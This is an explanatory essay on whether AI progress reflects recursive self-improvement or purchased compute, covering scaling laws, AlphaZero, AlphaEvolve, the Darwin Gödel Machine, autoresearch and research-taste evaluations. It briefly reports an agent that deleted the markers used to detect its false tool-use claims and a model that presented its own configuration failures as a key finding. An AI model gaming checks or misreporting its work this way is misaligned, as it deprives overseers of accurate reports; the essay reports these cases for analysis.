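The Gödel machine would pass on the last three, but only if it could find the proofs.

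Automated machine learning fails on the fourth and fifth questions largely because it fails on the third. If the product of one search can't help with the next, only something outside the loop can improve the next search. Between 2016 and 2018, people's ideas greatly reduced the computation each search needed, but someone who saw only the reduction could easily have mistaken it for a loop speeding itself up.

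In 2023 Bingham suggested that a large language model trained on the public record of machine learning, and given access to its own code, could conceivably improve itself repeatedly. Without such a model or new ideas from people, the main way to get more out of AutoML was to use more compute.

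## Whether buying capability with compute counts as recursion

A search that runs on more compute usually finds something better, as the architecture searches on hundreds of GPUs did. This counts as recursion only if the resulting capability is used to reduce the compute needed for the next gain. Often a laboratory only moves along a fixed curve, on which a given amount of compute yields a given level of capability. In other cases, earlier gains shift the curve itself, much as a mine gets more iron from each digger by forging some of its iron into better shovels.

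Buying capability with compute means that Q = f(C), where Q is capability, C is compute, and f stays the same however much anyone spends. In a recursive process, the gain from each round is g(C, Q), so a more capable system gets further than a less capable one on the same problem with the same compute. The process is recursive even if this difference is tiny.

### The best of N candidates

Suppose a program generates N candidate designs, scores them all and keeps the best. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the winner's expected lead over the average candidate depends only on N:

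| Candidates | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Each row takes ten times as much compute as the one above it and adds less to the lead. For large N, the lead grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so doubling it from 2.5 to 5 takes about two million candidates instead of 100. This is purely buying capability with compute, because the search doesn't change how much compute each candidate takes.

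It is generous to assume that the candidates' scores are independent. Lambert argues in Interconnects that thousands of similar agents will try similar things, which implies that their scores would be correlated. If the correlation between every pair were 0.5, each lead in the table would be multiplied by √0.5, or about 0.71. The best of 1,000 candidates would then be 2.3 standard deviations above the average, which is worse than the best of 100 independent ones.

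The program can also run in rounds, with a fixed compute budget per round that is initially enough for 100 candidates. Each round's candidates are variations on the last winner, so their scores centre on the winner's score, with the same spread as before. If each candidate always needed the same compute, the winning score would rise by 2.5 standard deviations every round. But suppose each winner also cuts the compute needed per candidate in the next round by 20 percent, as a model might by speeding up the training code. The same budget is then enough for 125 candidates in the second round and 156 in the third.

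| Round | Candidates on the same budget | Gain in that round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 931 | 3.2 |
| 21 | 8,674 | 3.8 |
| 46 | 2.3 million | 5.0 |

This loop is recursive, since the winner of each search helps with the next and the compute budget never rises. Yet its gains per round barely grow, because extra candidates add less and less even as each takes less compute to produce. After ten rounds the loop has gained about 28 standard deviations in total, compared with 25 for a search in which the compute per candidate never fell. The gain per round takes 45 rounds to double, and by then a candidate takes less than a twenty-thousandth of the compute it originally did.

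Gains would grow much faster if each winner improved the quality of the next candidates rather than their price. Suppose the number of candidates stayed at 100 but their spread widened by 20 percent every round, because a better designer proposes bolder variations that are just as likely to work. The gains would then be 2.5, 3.0 and 3.6, doubling about every four rounds, whereas a 20 percent improvement in price each round produces no noticeable speedup.

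### Scaling laws

The best-known curve of the fixed kind is the scaling law for training language models. It relates a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, to the compute spent on training:

L(C) = E + k · C^(−α)

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to many training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an α of 0.093 for a modern Transformer. At that value, ten times the compute reduces the avoidable part of the loss by about 19 percent, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. An earlier study with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens found an α of 0.154, at which halving takes about 90 times the compute. Either way, the compute needed for each further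 improvement rises steeply.

Benchmark scores follow a similar pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it rises about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for every tenfold increase. This relationship has looked close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, so each extra 15 points has required about ten times as much compute as the previous 15.

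The formula doesn't depend on which models a laboratory has already trained. A laboratory can train a hundred models, each larger than the last, and get steady improvement without recursion. Recursion occurs only when an earlier model helps produce a later one, such as by filtering its data or writing its training code.

### Extra computation at answer time

A trained model can also use more compute when it answers. It can write out a long chain of reasoning first, or produce many answers and use a check to choose among them (best-of-N search). Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved capability about as much as ten times more pre-training compute would have, although each answer became more expensive. Every question needs the extra compute again. The model's weights don't change, so answering a thousand hard questions doesn't make it better at the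 next one.

More spending at answer time also has diminishing returns. METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model that hobbyists compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. From interviews with human contributors, METR estimated that each 1 percent gain in speed cost about $2,500 in labour.

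A laboratory can turn this use of compute into something closer to recursion by training the model on its own best answers. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem in one attempt out of ten. Ten attempts will include at least one correct answer 65 percent of the time. If training on the correct answers raises the success rate to one in three, that figure rises to 98 percent for the same compute. The model can now solve harder problems, and those solutions become the next training examples. This only works if there is a reliable way to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

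### Self-play in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, consists almost entirely of this kind of loop. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, by playing against itself:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search looks ahead from the position. It spends most of its effort on moves that the network rates highly or that have worked out well so far in the search.
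3. The program plays a move, favouring those the search examined most, and continues in this way to the end of the game.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's preferences and its estimate towards the actual result.
5. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the training step minimises

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

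where z is the result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, πₐ is the share of the search's effort that went to move a, and pₐ is the network's probability for that move. For example, the network might give three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, while the search, having looked ahead, divides its effort 25, 70 and 5. Training pushes the network towards the second set of numbers. When a similar position comes up again, the search starts with the better move already on top and can use its time to look deeper.

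The search has to play better than the network alone, or the network would have nothing to learn from it. DeepMind measured this difference for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, the network alone scored 3,055 and the same network with search scored 5,185.

AlphaZero meets the basic condition for recursion. The product of each round does part of the work in the next, and progress continued on a fixed set of machines. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after about four hours of training. Total compute rises in any process that keeps running, so the relevant measure is compute per hour, which stayed the same while the games became better training material. If the first, random network had guided every search, the learner could only have imitated searches with random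 guidance.

Still, AlphaZero is a borderline case. People wrote its architecture, search procedure and training rule, and none of these change during training. The network generates better training data as it improves only because good data for a chess player consist of good chess. Its skill does not help it design networks. The most similar systems in AutoML are the optimisers that Metz and colleagues had train one another, since they too sped up their own training within a form that people had fixed. The rules of chess also give AlphaZero a perfect evaluator, which AI research as a whole lacks.

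### The case that progress is mostly compute

Anthropic forecasts that the trend, "given enough compute", leads to a model that builds its own successor. This condition leaves open how much of the improvement would come from compute. Automated research might mostly be a way of buying capability with compute, with agents using the compute instead of people. The agents also run on compute, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

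The best evidence for this view concerns where past improvements in algorithms came from. Gundlach and colleagues measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach a certain performance, the new one needs only C/f(C). An improvement benefits a student as much as a large company if f is the same for every amount of compute, but it benefits whoever has the most compute the most if f rises with C.

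One set of experiments compared Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Improvements to the Transformer since 2017, such as new activation functions, helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

They then extended the curves to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

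| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and quantity of data | 3.7 times |
| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6 times |
| Together | about 3,360 times |

The gains from the first two changes depend on the compute budget, and they make up 88 percent of the total when measured logarithmically. At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, all algorithmic progress over the decade might have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware under Moore's law.

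If this is right, much apparent progress in algorithms was a by-product of buying compute. Training budgets for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and an old invention whose value rises with budget will seem to produce new savings every year even if nobody discovers anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that use a "mixture of experts", an architecture that activates only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency grows about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary modern Transformer.

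In such a world, an automated researcher with fixed compute could not fully use an algorithm that has large benefits only at large scale. It might also never recognise such an algorithm, because the improvement would look modest in small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the first problem with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also increases.

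The 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which no model had more than 29 million parameters. They also depend heavily on how well LSTMs scale, which few people have studied, and the analysis ends before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless accept the main finding that past progress favoured large scales.

### The case that better algorithms save more than they use

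Their reply to it is that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because their employers were buying more compute every year, which made such algorithms the most useful ones to find. A laboratory with a fixed supply of compute would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do. The past bias towards scale would then reflect what researchers were looking for, and an AI system told to improve itself on fixed compute could look for these other methods instead.

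There is some evidence that such savings exist. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. This progress is hard to explain as a by-product of ever larger compute budgets, because GPT-2's loss became a small target by industry standards and took less and less compute to reach.

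A search for better algorithms also uses compute, which has to be weighed against the compute it saves. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, for example, found changes that reduced the training time of a language model by 1 percent. Suppose a laboratory uses 10²⁵ operations a year for training, and a search that takes 10²² operations finds a 1 percent saving. The laboratory saves 10²³ operations a year, ten times what the search used. But it has only 1 percent more compute for its next search, which will probably find little more than it would have found anyway, so the saving adds almost nothing to the loop.

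Whether the loop accelerates depends on how fast efficiency grows relative to research input. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects estimates of this. Across several fields of AI, each doubling of research input has led to between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency. A later estimate that allows for other kinds of progress is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Values above one favour acceleration, and Davidson and colleagues think it about 50 percent likely that software improvements alone could sustain it.

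It is hard to separate the effects of labour and compute in these estimates. In figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Because both inputs rose together, we can't tell from the record what would have happened if only one had. In automated research on fixed compute, the number of researchers could rise enormously while the number of chips stayed the same.

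### Whether research labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate what would happen. The key quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and the labour of researchers, human or artificial. Nordhaus's model used the same kind of number for labour and information capital. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research effort is

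F(K, L) = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is labour, and γ sets the weight of compute. Let γ be one half and let K and L both start at 1, so that effort is also 1. If σ is 2, a hundred times as much labour raises effort about 30 times. If σ is 0.5, the same increase in labour doesn't quite double it, and no amount of labour could raise it beyond 2. Researchers in the first case can replace experiments with careful thought. In the second they end up waiting for chips.

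To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and a company moves a larger share of its spending towards compute, the two are substitutes. They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and fitted two models:

| What labour combines with | Estimate of σ | Implication |
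|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | Labour can replace compute |
| The number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Labour can hardly replace experiments |

The theory rules out a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both models seem reasonable. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories spent proportionally more on compute, which suggests that they substituted it for labor. But the largest models grew so fast that a single experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. The laboratories kept paying for such experiments anyway, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

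The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also means that once the second model controls for training compute, its estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with prices. The headcounts include people not involved in research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

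Epoch AI later estimated a very different division of compute, with about 10 percent of OpenAI's research-and-development compute in 2024 going to final training runs and 90 percent to experiments and other training that did not go directly into a released model. Later work found similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the open model family OLMo 3. If the ratio had stayed constant, using the wrong value would shift only the intercept in the first model and would not affect its estimate. But if experiments took a growing share of compute over the decade, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive.

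The second model may also understate the benefit of better algorithms. In that model, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size but don't increase the number of experiments, because the company uses the same efficiency gains to train a larger model, which needs larger experiments. But a laboratory short of compute could stop enlarging its models and run more experiments of the old size instead. The loop could then continue even if labour and experiments were strict complements, as long as the efficiency of running experiments grew as fast as AI labour.

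Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper version would vary only the amount of AI labour. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. If the managers said doubling only the researchers would achieve very little, that would favour the second model.

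### When AI supplies the compute

A compute bottleneck wouldn't rule out recursion if AI also helped produce the compute. Besides the software loop, Davidson and colleagues describe one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Historically, each doubling of research input in hardware has led to roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. A company that rents its chips buys compute from outside the loop, but if the system includes the chip designers and factories, and AI does their work, the loop produces those chips itself.

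Money can also create a feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue or investment that pays for more compute to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within AI companies. A bakery that spends its profits on a second oven has the same kind of loop. In the AI case, greater capability does lead to more compute, but it does so through customers and investors, and the effect would disappear in any comparison that held compute fixed.

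Investors also limit how quickly spending on compute can grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they would rather raise investment in tenfold steps, checking the returns each time, than commit to a thousandfold increase at once. If longer lead times slow the growth of compute, as the paper expects, progress that depends on buying compute should slow too. If progress continued at the old rate anyway, that would be better evidence for recursion than any progress made in the years when compute was growing fourfold.

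### Telling a purchase from recursion

The most direct test of a particular system is to hold total compute fixed, including the compute that runs the agents as well as what goes into experiments and training. If the total left out the agents, a laboratory could move compute from training runs to thousands of coding agents and seem to have made its research more efficient.

Laboratories rarely hold compute fixed, but an observer can still compare a gain with what scaling alone would have produced. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, about 12 times the compute would have produced the same gain. If Anthropic used five times as much, scaling would account for roughly 10 of the 16 points, and the rest would have to come from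 better algorithms, better data and more computation at answer time. The real ratio is not public, and data on the training compute of leading models have been scarce since 2024.

A remainder of this kind doesn't prove recursion, because people may have found all of the improvements. Some of it may also come from older algorithms that work better at larger scale, as in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting. Recursion requires the product to do the next search, which a laboratory could test by giving the new model and its predecessor the same search on the same budget. If the results were equally good, the new model would have contributed nothing as a designer, however capable it was at other things. Architecture search fails this test, the loop that produces candidates that take less compute passes by a small margin, and AlphaZero passes easily within its game.

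For a leading language model, a complete comparison would require training two full-size successors, one designed with the help of each model being compared. Training small successors instead would make the comparison affordable, but it would miss any improvement that helps only at large scale.

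## Language-model agents as designers of machine-learning systems

Architecture searches chose from a fixed list of parts, but an agent that writes code can propose any program the computer will run, including a new kind of layer, a new optimiser or a different way to filter the data.

This freedom is of little use without good proposals. AutoML-Zero's random programs almost never worked, and a full programming language allows far more ways to write something useless. A language model has learned from research papers and working code, so most of what it writes at least runs. The important difference for recursion is that if a language model helps to build a better one, a laboratory can use the better model to continue the search.

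### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A user gives it a description of the problem, a starting program (usually a naive one) and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs on the task. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and has a language model "mutate" some of the better ones. AlphaEvolve then compiles and scores the new versions and adds only the correct, high-scoring ones to the population.

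This is close to the evolutionary search behind AmoebaNet, except that a language model can rewrite a whole function in a way that is likely to make sense. The search also needs a way to keep a single lucky design from taking over. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve can run several populations separately, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

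Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure, including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the kernels that multiply matrices (*Towards Scientific Intelligence*, 2025). A kernel is a short program that carries out one operation on a chip. The matrices in a large model don't fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. One such kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tiles than with the rule Google's engineers had written. The change cut the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 1 percent.

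A 23 percent speed-up cuts the kernel's running time by about 19 percent. If that shortened the whole of training by 1 percent, the kernel had accounted for only about 5 percent of training time, so even eliminating the kernel's running time would have saved only that much. An agent that improves one component at a time repeatedly reaches this limit and has to move on to the next component.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so in this case the result of the search was used to train the next designer. It made training more efficient, but there is no evidence that it improved the designer's proposals.

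*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, also describes experts who spent many months specifying their goals. They kept finding constraints they had never written down because a human colleague would not have needed to be told. For instance, an evaluator that scored kernels only on speed would give its top score to a kernel that skipped half of the multiplication.

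### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program the user gives it, while its own code stays as Google's engineers wrote it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from May 2025, is a coding agent that works on itself. A coding agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, often called the harness, which supplies the model's instructions, its tools for editing files, and rules for when to stop. The harness is just code, so the agent can edit it. One round goes like this:

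1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants so far.
2. The parent looks through records of problems it failed to solve and proposes a change to its own harness.
3. The parent writes the change, which produces a child.
4. The software tests the child on a set of coding problems. It adds the child to the archive if the child can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

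The archive keeps mediocre agents because a change that does nothing by itself may become the basis for a later success.

The first agent solved 20 percent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults reported in open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Many of the useful changes were mundane. For example, agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, or made several attempts at a problem and picked the best.

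For this to be recursive, an agent that is better at the benchmark must also be better at rewriting itself. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) defends this link by defining self-improvement as a coding task, which is plausible, since fixing someone else's program and fixing your own take much the same skills. There is also some direct evidence from a comparison run in which the original agent wrote every modification, instead of the improved agents. Scores still rose, but by less, and the difference is the part of the gain that came from recursion rather than trial and error.

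The rule for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed throughout, and the agents could not modify it. Later systems have relaxed this restriction. One called Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the SWE-bench runs, also stayed fixed, and that was the bigger constraint. In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 72.7 percent on a standard version of SWE-bench with a very simple harness. The problems were not exactly the same, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but switching to a new model seems to have raised the score more than 80 rounds of rewriting the code around an old one did.

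People also chose the benchmarks, and one experiment showed why that choice is hard to automate. The researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect the false claims.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a tiny program that gives an agent "a small but real LLM training setup" and lets it experiment overnight (Karpathy, 2026). Its introduction is written as if from a future in which swarms of agents believe they have reached "the 10,205th generation of the code base".

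It consists of three files. The first prepares the data and never changes. The second, about 630 lines long, contains a small language model, its optimiser and its training loop, and the agent may rewrite any of it. The third is a page of instructions in ordinary English, and is the only file a person normally edits. The agent makes a change, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks how well the model predicts text it was not trained on. The agent keeps the change if the result is better and otherwise goes back to the previous version. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* puts the rate at 12 experiments an hour on one GPU, or about 100 a night.

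Garry's List reproduces the log of one run, in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 improvements. Most of these were tuning, though the agent could have invented a new architecture. It halved the batch size (the amount of text processed before each adjustment to the parameters), raised some learning rates and shortened the stretch of text that some attention layers cover. The reason given in the log for the smaller batch is "more steps", meaning more adjustments in the same five minutes. The smaller batch might not help in a run lasting a month, the same problem that early stopping caused in AutoML.

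A longer run gives some reassurance on this point. Verdent, a maker of coding tools, cites a VentureBeat report that Karpathy left the agent running for two days. It tried about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements that worked together. They cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, on code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. That is a saving of 11 percent, or a little over half a percent per improvement. This test was different from the five-minute runs and much longer, so luck on the short test can't explain the gain.

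The agent and the model it builds are both language models, but the new model trains in two hours and is only about as capable as GPT-2, so it can't replace the agent as designer. To produce a replacement, someone would have to run the same procedure on a model as large as the agent's own, and five-minute experiments would be too short for that.

### Agents and classical tuning methods

An agent that mostly tunes settings is doing hyperparameter optimisation (HPO), a job that software has done for over a decade. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues that agents which only adjust numbers within a fixed architecture "offer little beyond classical HPO tools".

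*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared four classical methods, four based on language models and one hybrid on Karpathy's task. In a fixed search space, the classical methods found better settings than the language-model methods. The language models had the full history of earlier trials, yet they proposed networks too large for the GPU's memory about as often as random search did. They seemed to have learned how people train Transformers, but they did not keep track of the results of earlier trials.

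The hybrid, Centaur, beat every other method, even when its language model had only 0.8 billion parameters. It pairs the language model with CMA-ES, a classical method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution around its current best guess. After each batch, CMA-ES shifts the distribution towards the better candidates and stretches it in the directions that have led to better candidates. CMA-ES keeps track of the search, and Centaur shows the language model the distribution's centre, width and shape so that the model can apply what it knows about training.

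The result applies to fairly small language models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. The fixed search space also removed an agent's main advantage, the ability to write something outside that space. The result is still a useful corrective, because some of what agents do overnight is ordinary hyperparameter search, which an older program may do better and with far less compute.

### The five questions again

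| Question | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the design work? | A language model proposes; people set the problem, starting program and evaluator | The agent proposes and writes changes; people set the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents | The agent proposes, runs and selects; a person writes the instructions and fixes the score |
| What does the work change? | Any code that an evaluator can score, including training kernels | The harness around a fixed model | A small model's architecture, optimiser and settings |
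| Does the product become the next designer? | Only indirectly, through later Gemini models | Yes, any child in the archive can become a parent | No |
| Does the gain survive when compute and labour stay fixed? | A saving of about 1 percent in training time | Partly, judging by the run in which only the original agent made changes | The trained model gets better, but the agent does not |
| Do gains persist over rounds? | Not shown for the loop through Gemini | For 80 rounds, with one model | For hundreds of experiments, with one designer |

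The Darwin Gödel Machine has the tightest self-improvement loop of the three systems, but it can change only the harness, the software around the model. AlphaEvolve can change how the model itself is trained, but its changes barely affect how good a designer the resulting model is. A laboratory whose agents improved both the harness and the next model's training would combine the two approaches, and it would then need an evaluator for the combined system.

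### A survey of 1,250 papers

These three are a small part of a literature that has grown very quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves and by who checks the improvement. In 393, the system improves while in use, for instance by revising its answers or rewriting its harness. In 340, it trains on data or rewards it has produced itself. Another 318 are about improving the evaluator, and 139 are about AI doing research, a category that includes AlphaEvolve and autoresearch. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

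The survey's second axis is loop closure, which has three degrees. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic score selects the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to release. In the third, no human reviews the changes or the results. Nearly all of the papers fall into the second group, and the third is rare in every category. Within the third group, Chen and colleagues consider systems that rewrite their own evaluator the most consequential. They call this open-ended recursive self-improvement, and they call everything that works towards a fixed outside test "bounded self-refinement".

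Chen and colleagues also find that how well a system improves itself depends on how trustworthy its evaluator is. They rank formal proof checkers as the most trustworthy and a model's assessment of its own work as the least. Language models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback mostly fail, and sometimes make it worse. Newer systems therefore tend to run the code, consult a database or call a solver, which they describe as "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

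The counts are approximate. Three-quarters of the papers appeared in 2026, simple rules and a single annotator were used to sort the papers, and about one in seven of those added in a second round of searching was off topic. A bigger limitation is that the counts include work inside AI companies only if the companies publish it.

Researchers apply the label much more widely than this classification would allow. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) identified 114 studies up to mid-October 2026 that ran an improvement loop and tested the result, and in 90 of them the researchers call their own loop recursive self-improvement. A high share was to be expected, because the search covered only papers that use the phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract. But if Chen and colleagues are even roughly right, most of those 90 loops work towards a fixed test chosen by people.

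### TasteVal

All three systems start from a problem and a score that people chose. The remaining work is choosing problems, deciding which experiments are worth running, and working out what the results mean. This takes judgement, which AI researchers usually call "research taste".

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the last two of these. The model under test acts as a "Researcher" that describes experiments in words. A separate agent, the "Coder", always running on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU) and reports back. Because the Coder is always the same, a model can't score higher by being a better programmer. The eight unpublished tasks include selecting pre-training data, training language models and hardening a model against adversarial prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of GPU time.

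Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, using the same Coder and budget but no AI advice, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the baseline expert needed all 40 hours to reach a final score and a model passed that score after 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

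Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay. The multiplier of the best available models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's final score, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, without accelerating. The two trends are compatible because late improvements take much more compute than early ones, so a modest lead in quality can amount to a large lead in compute. Suppose an expert's score is 80 after ten hours, 90 after twenty and 100 after forty, and a model's is 90, 100 and 110 at the same points. The model's final score is only 10 percent better, but the model reached 100 in half the time, so its multiplier is 2.

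The figure of 2.3 also leaves out some compute. TasteVal counts the GPU time used by experiments but not the tokens the Researcher generates while thinking, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that more thinking tends to raise the multiplier. At their price of $2.50 an hour, forty GPU hours cost $100, so most of the $282 was spent on running language models. A test of recursion with total compute held fixed would have to count the compute used to run those models too. The figure shows that Opus 5.5 gets more out of each experiment, which is valuable to a laboratory short of GPUs for experiments, but it doesn't show that the whole process takes less compute.

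An AI grader sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, some combined published components in a new way, and a few altered a component. None of the models' or human experts' submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. Of the experts' submissions, 72 percent were new combinations and 8 percent had an altered component. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little to invent a component, or the tasks may not require one, so the lack of inventions doesn't show a weakness specific to the models.

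The transcripts show one weakness specific to the models. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had no good way to tell a real improvement from chance.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on the work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the first round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standard that Epoch applies to employees, so a model would need to score 100 percent on a task before Epoch could hand it over.

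In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with an average of 65 percent. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of its runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

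*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, found that newer models had still not reached the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

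Before publishing in October, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. The removal makes the result look a little worse than it is, because a test that drops tasks once models pass them will tend to show models failing at those that remain.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Fable 5.1 had a compute multiplier of 1.68 on seven of the TasteVal tasks, though the interval included parity with the experts. The same model met 65 percent of Epoch's requirements in October.

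One reason is that the tests apply different standards. TasteVal measures how quickly a model reaches a score that a person also reached. Epoch judges whether the work is good enough to use, and one serious error may make a report unusable, however quickly it was written. A model can therefore do a well-defined job twice as fast as an expert and still need a person to edit all its other work.

The tests also differ in how much feedback the model gets. A TasteVal Researcher can get a validation score for every submission, usually within ten minutes, whereas a model planning a project for Epoch has to judge the plan's quality itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts it was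 measured against had worked with the score. Still, the drop is in the direction Epoch's results would suggest.

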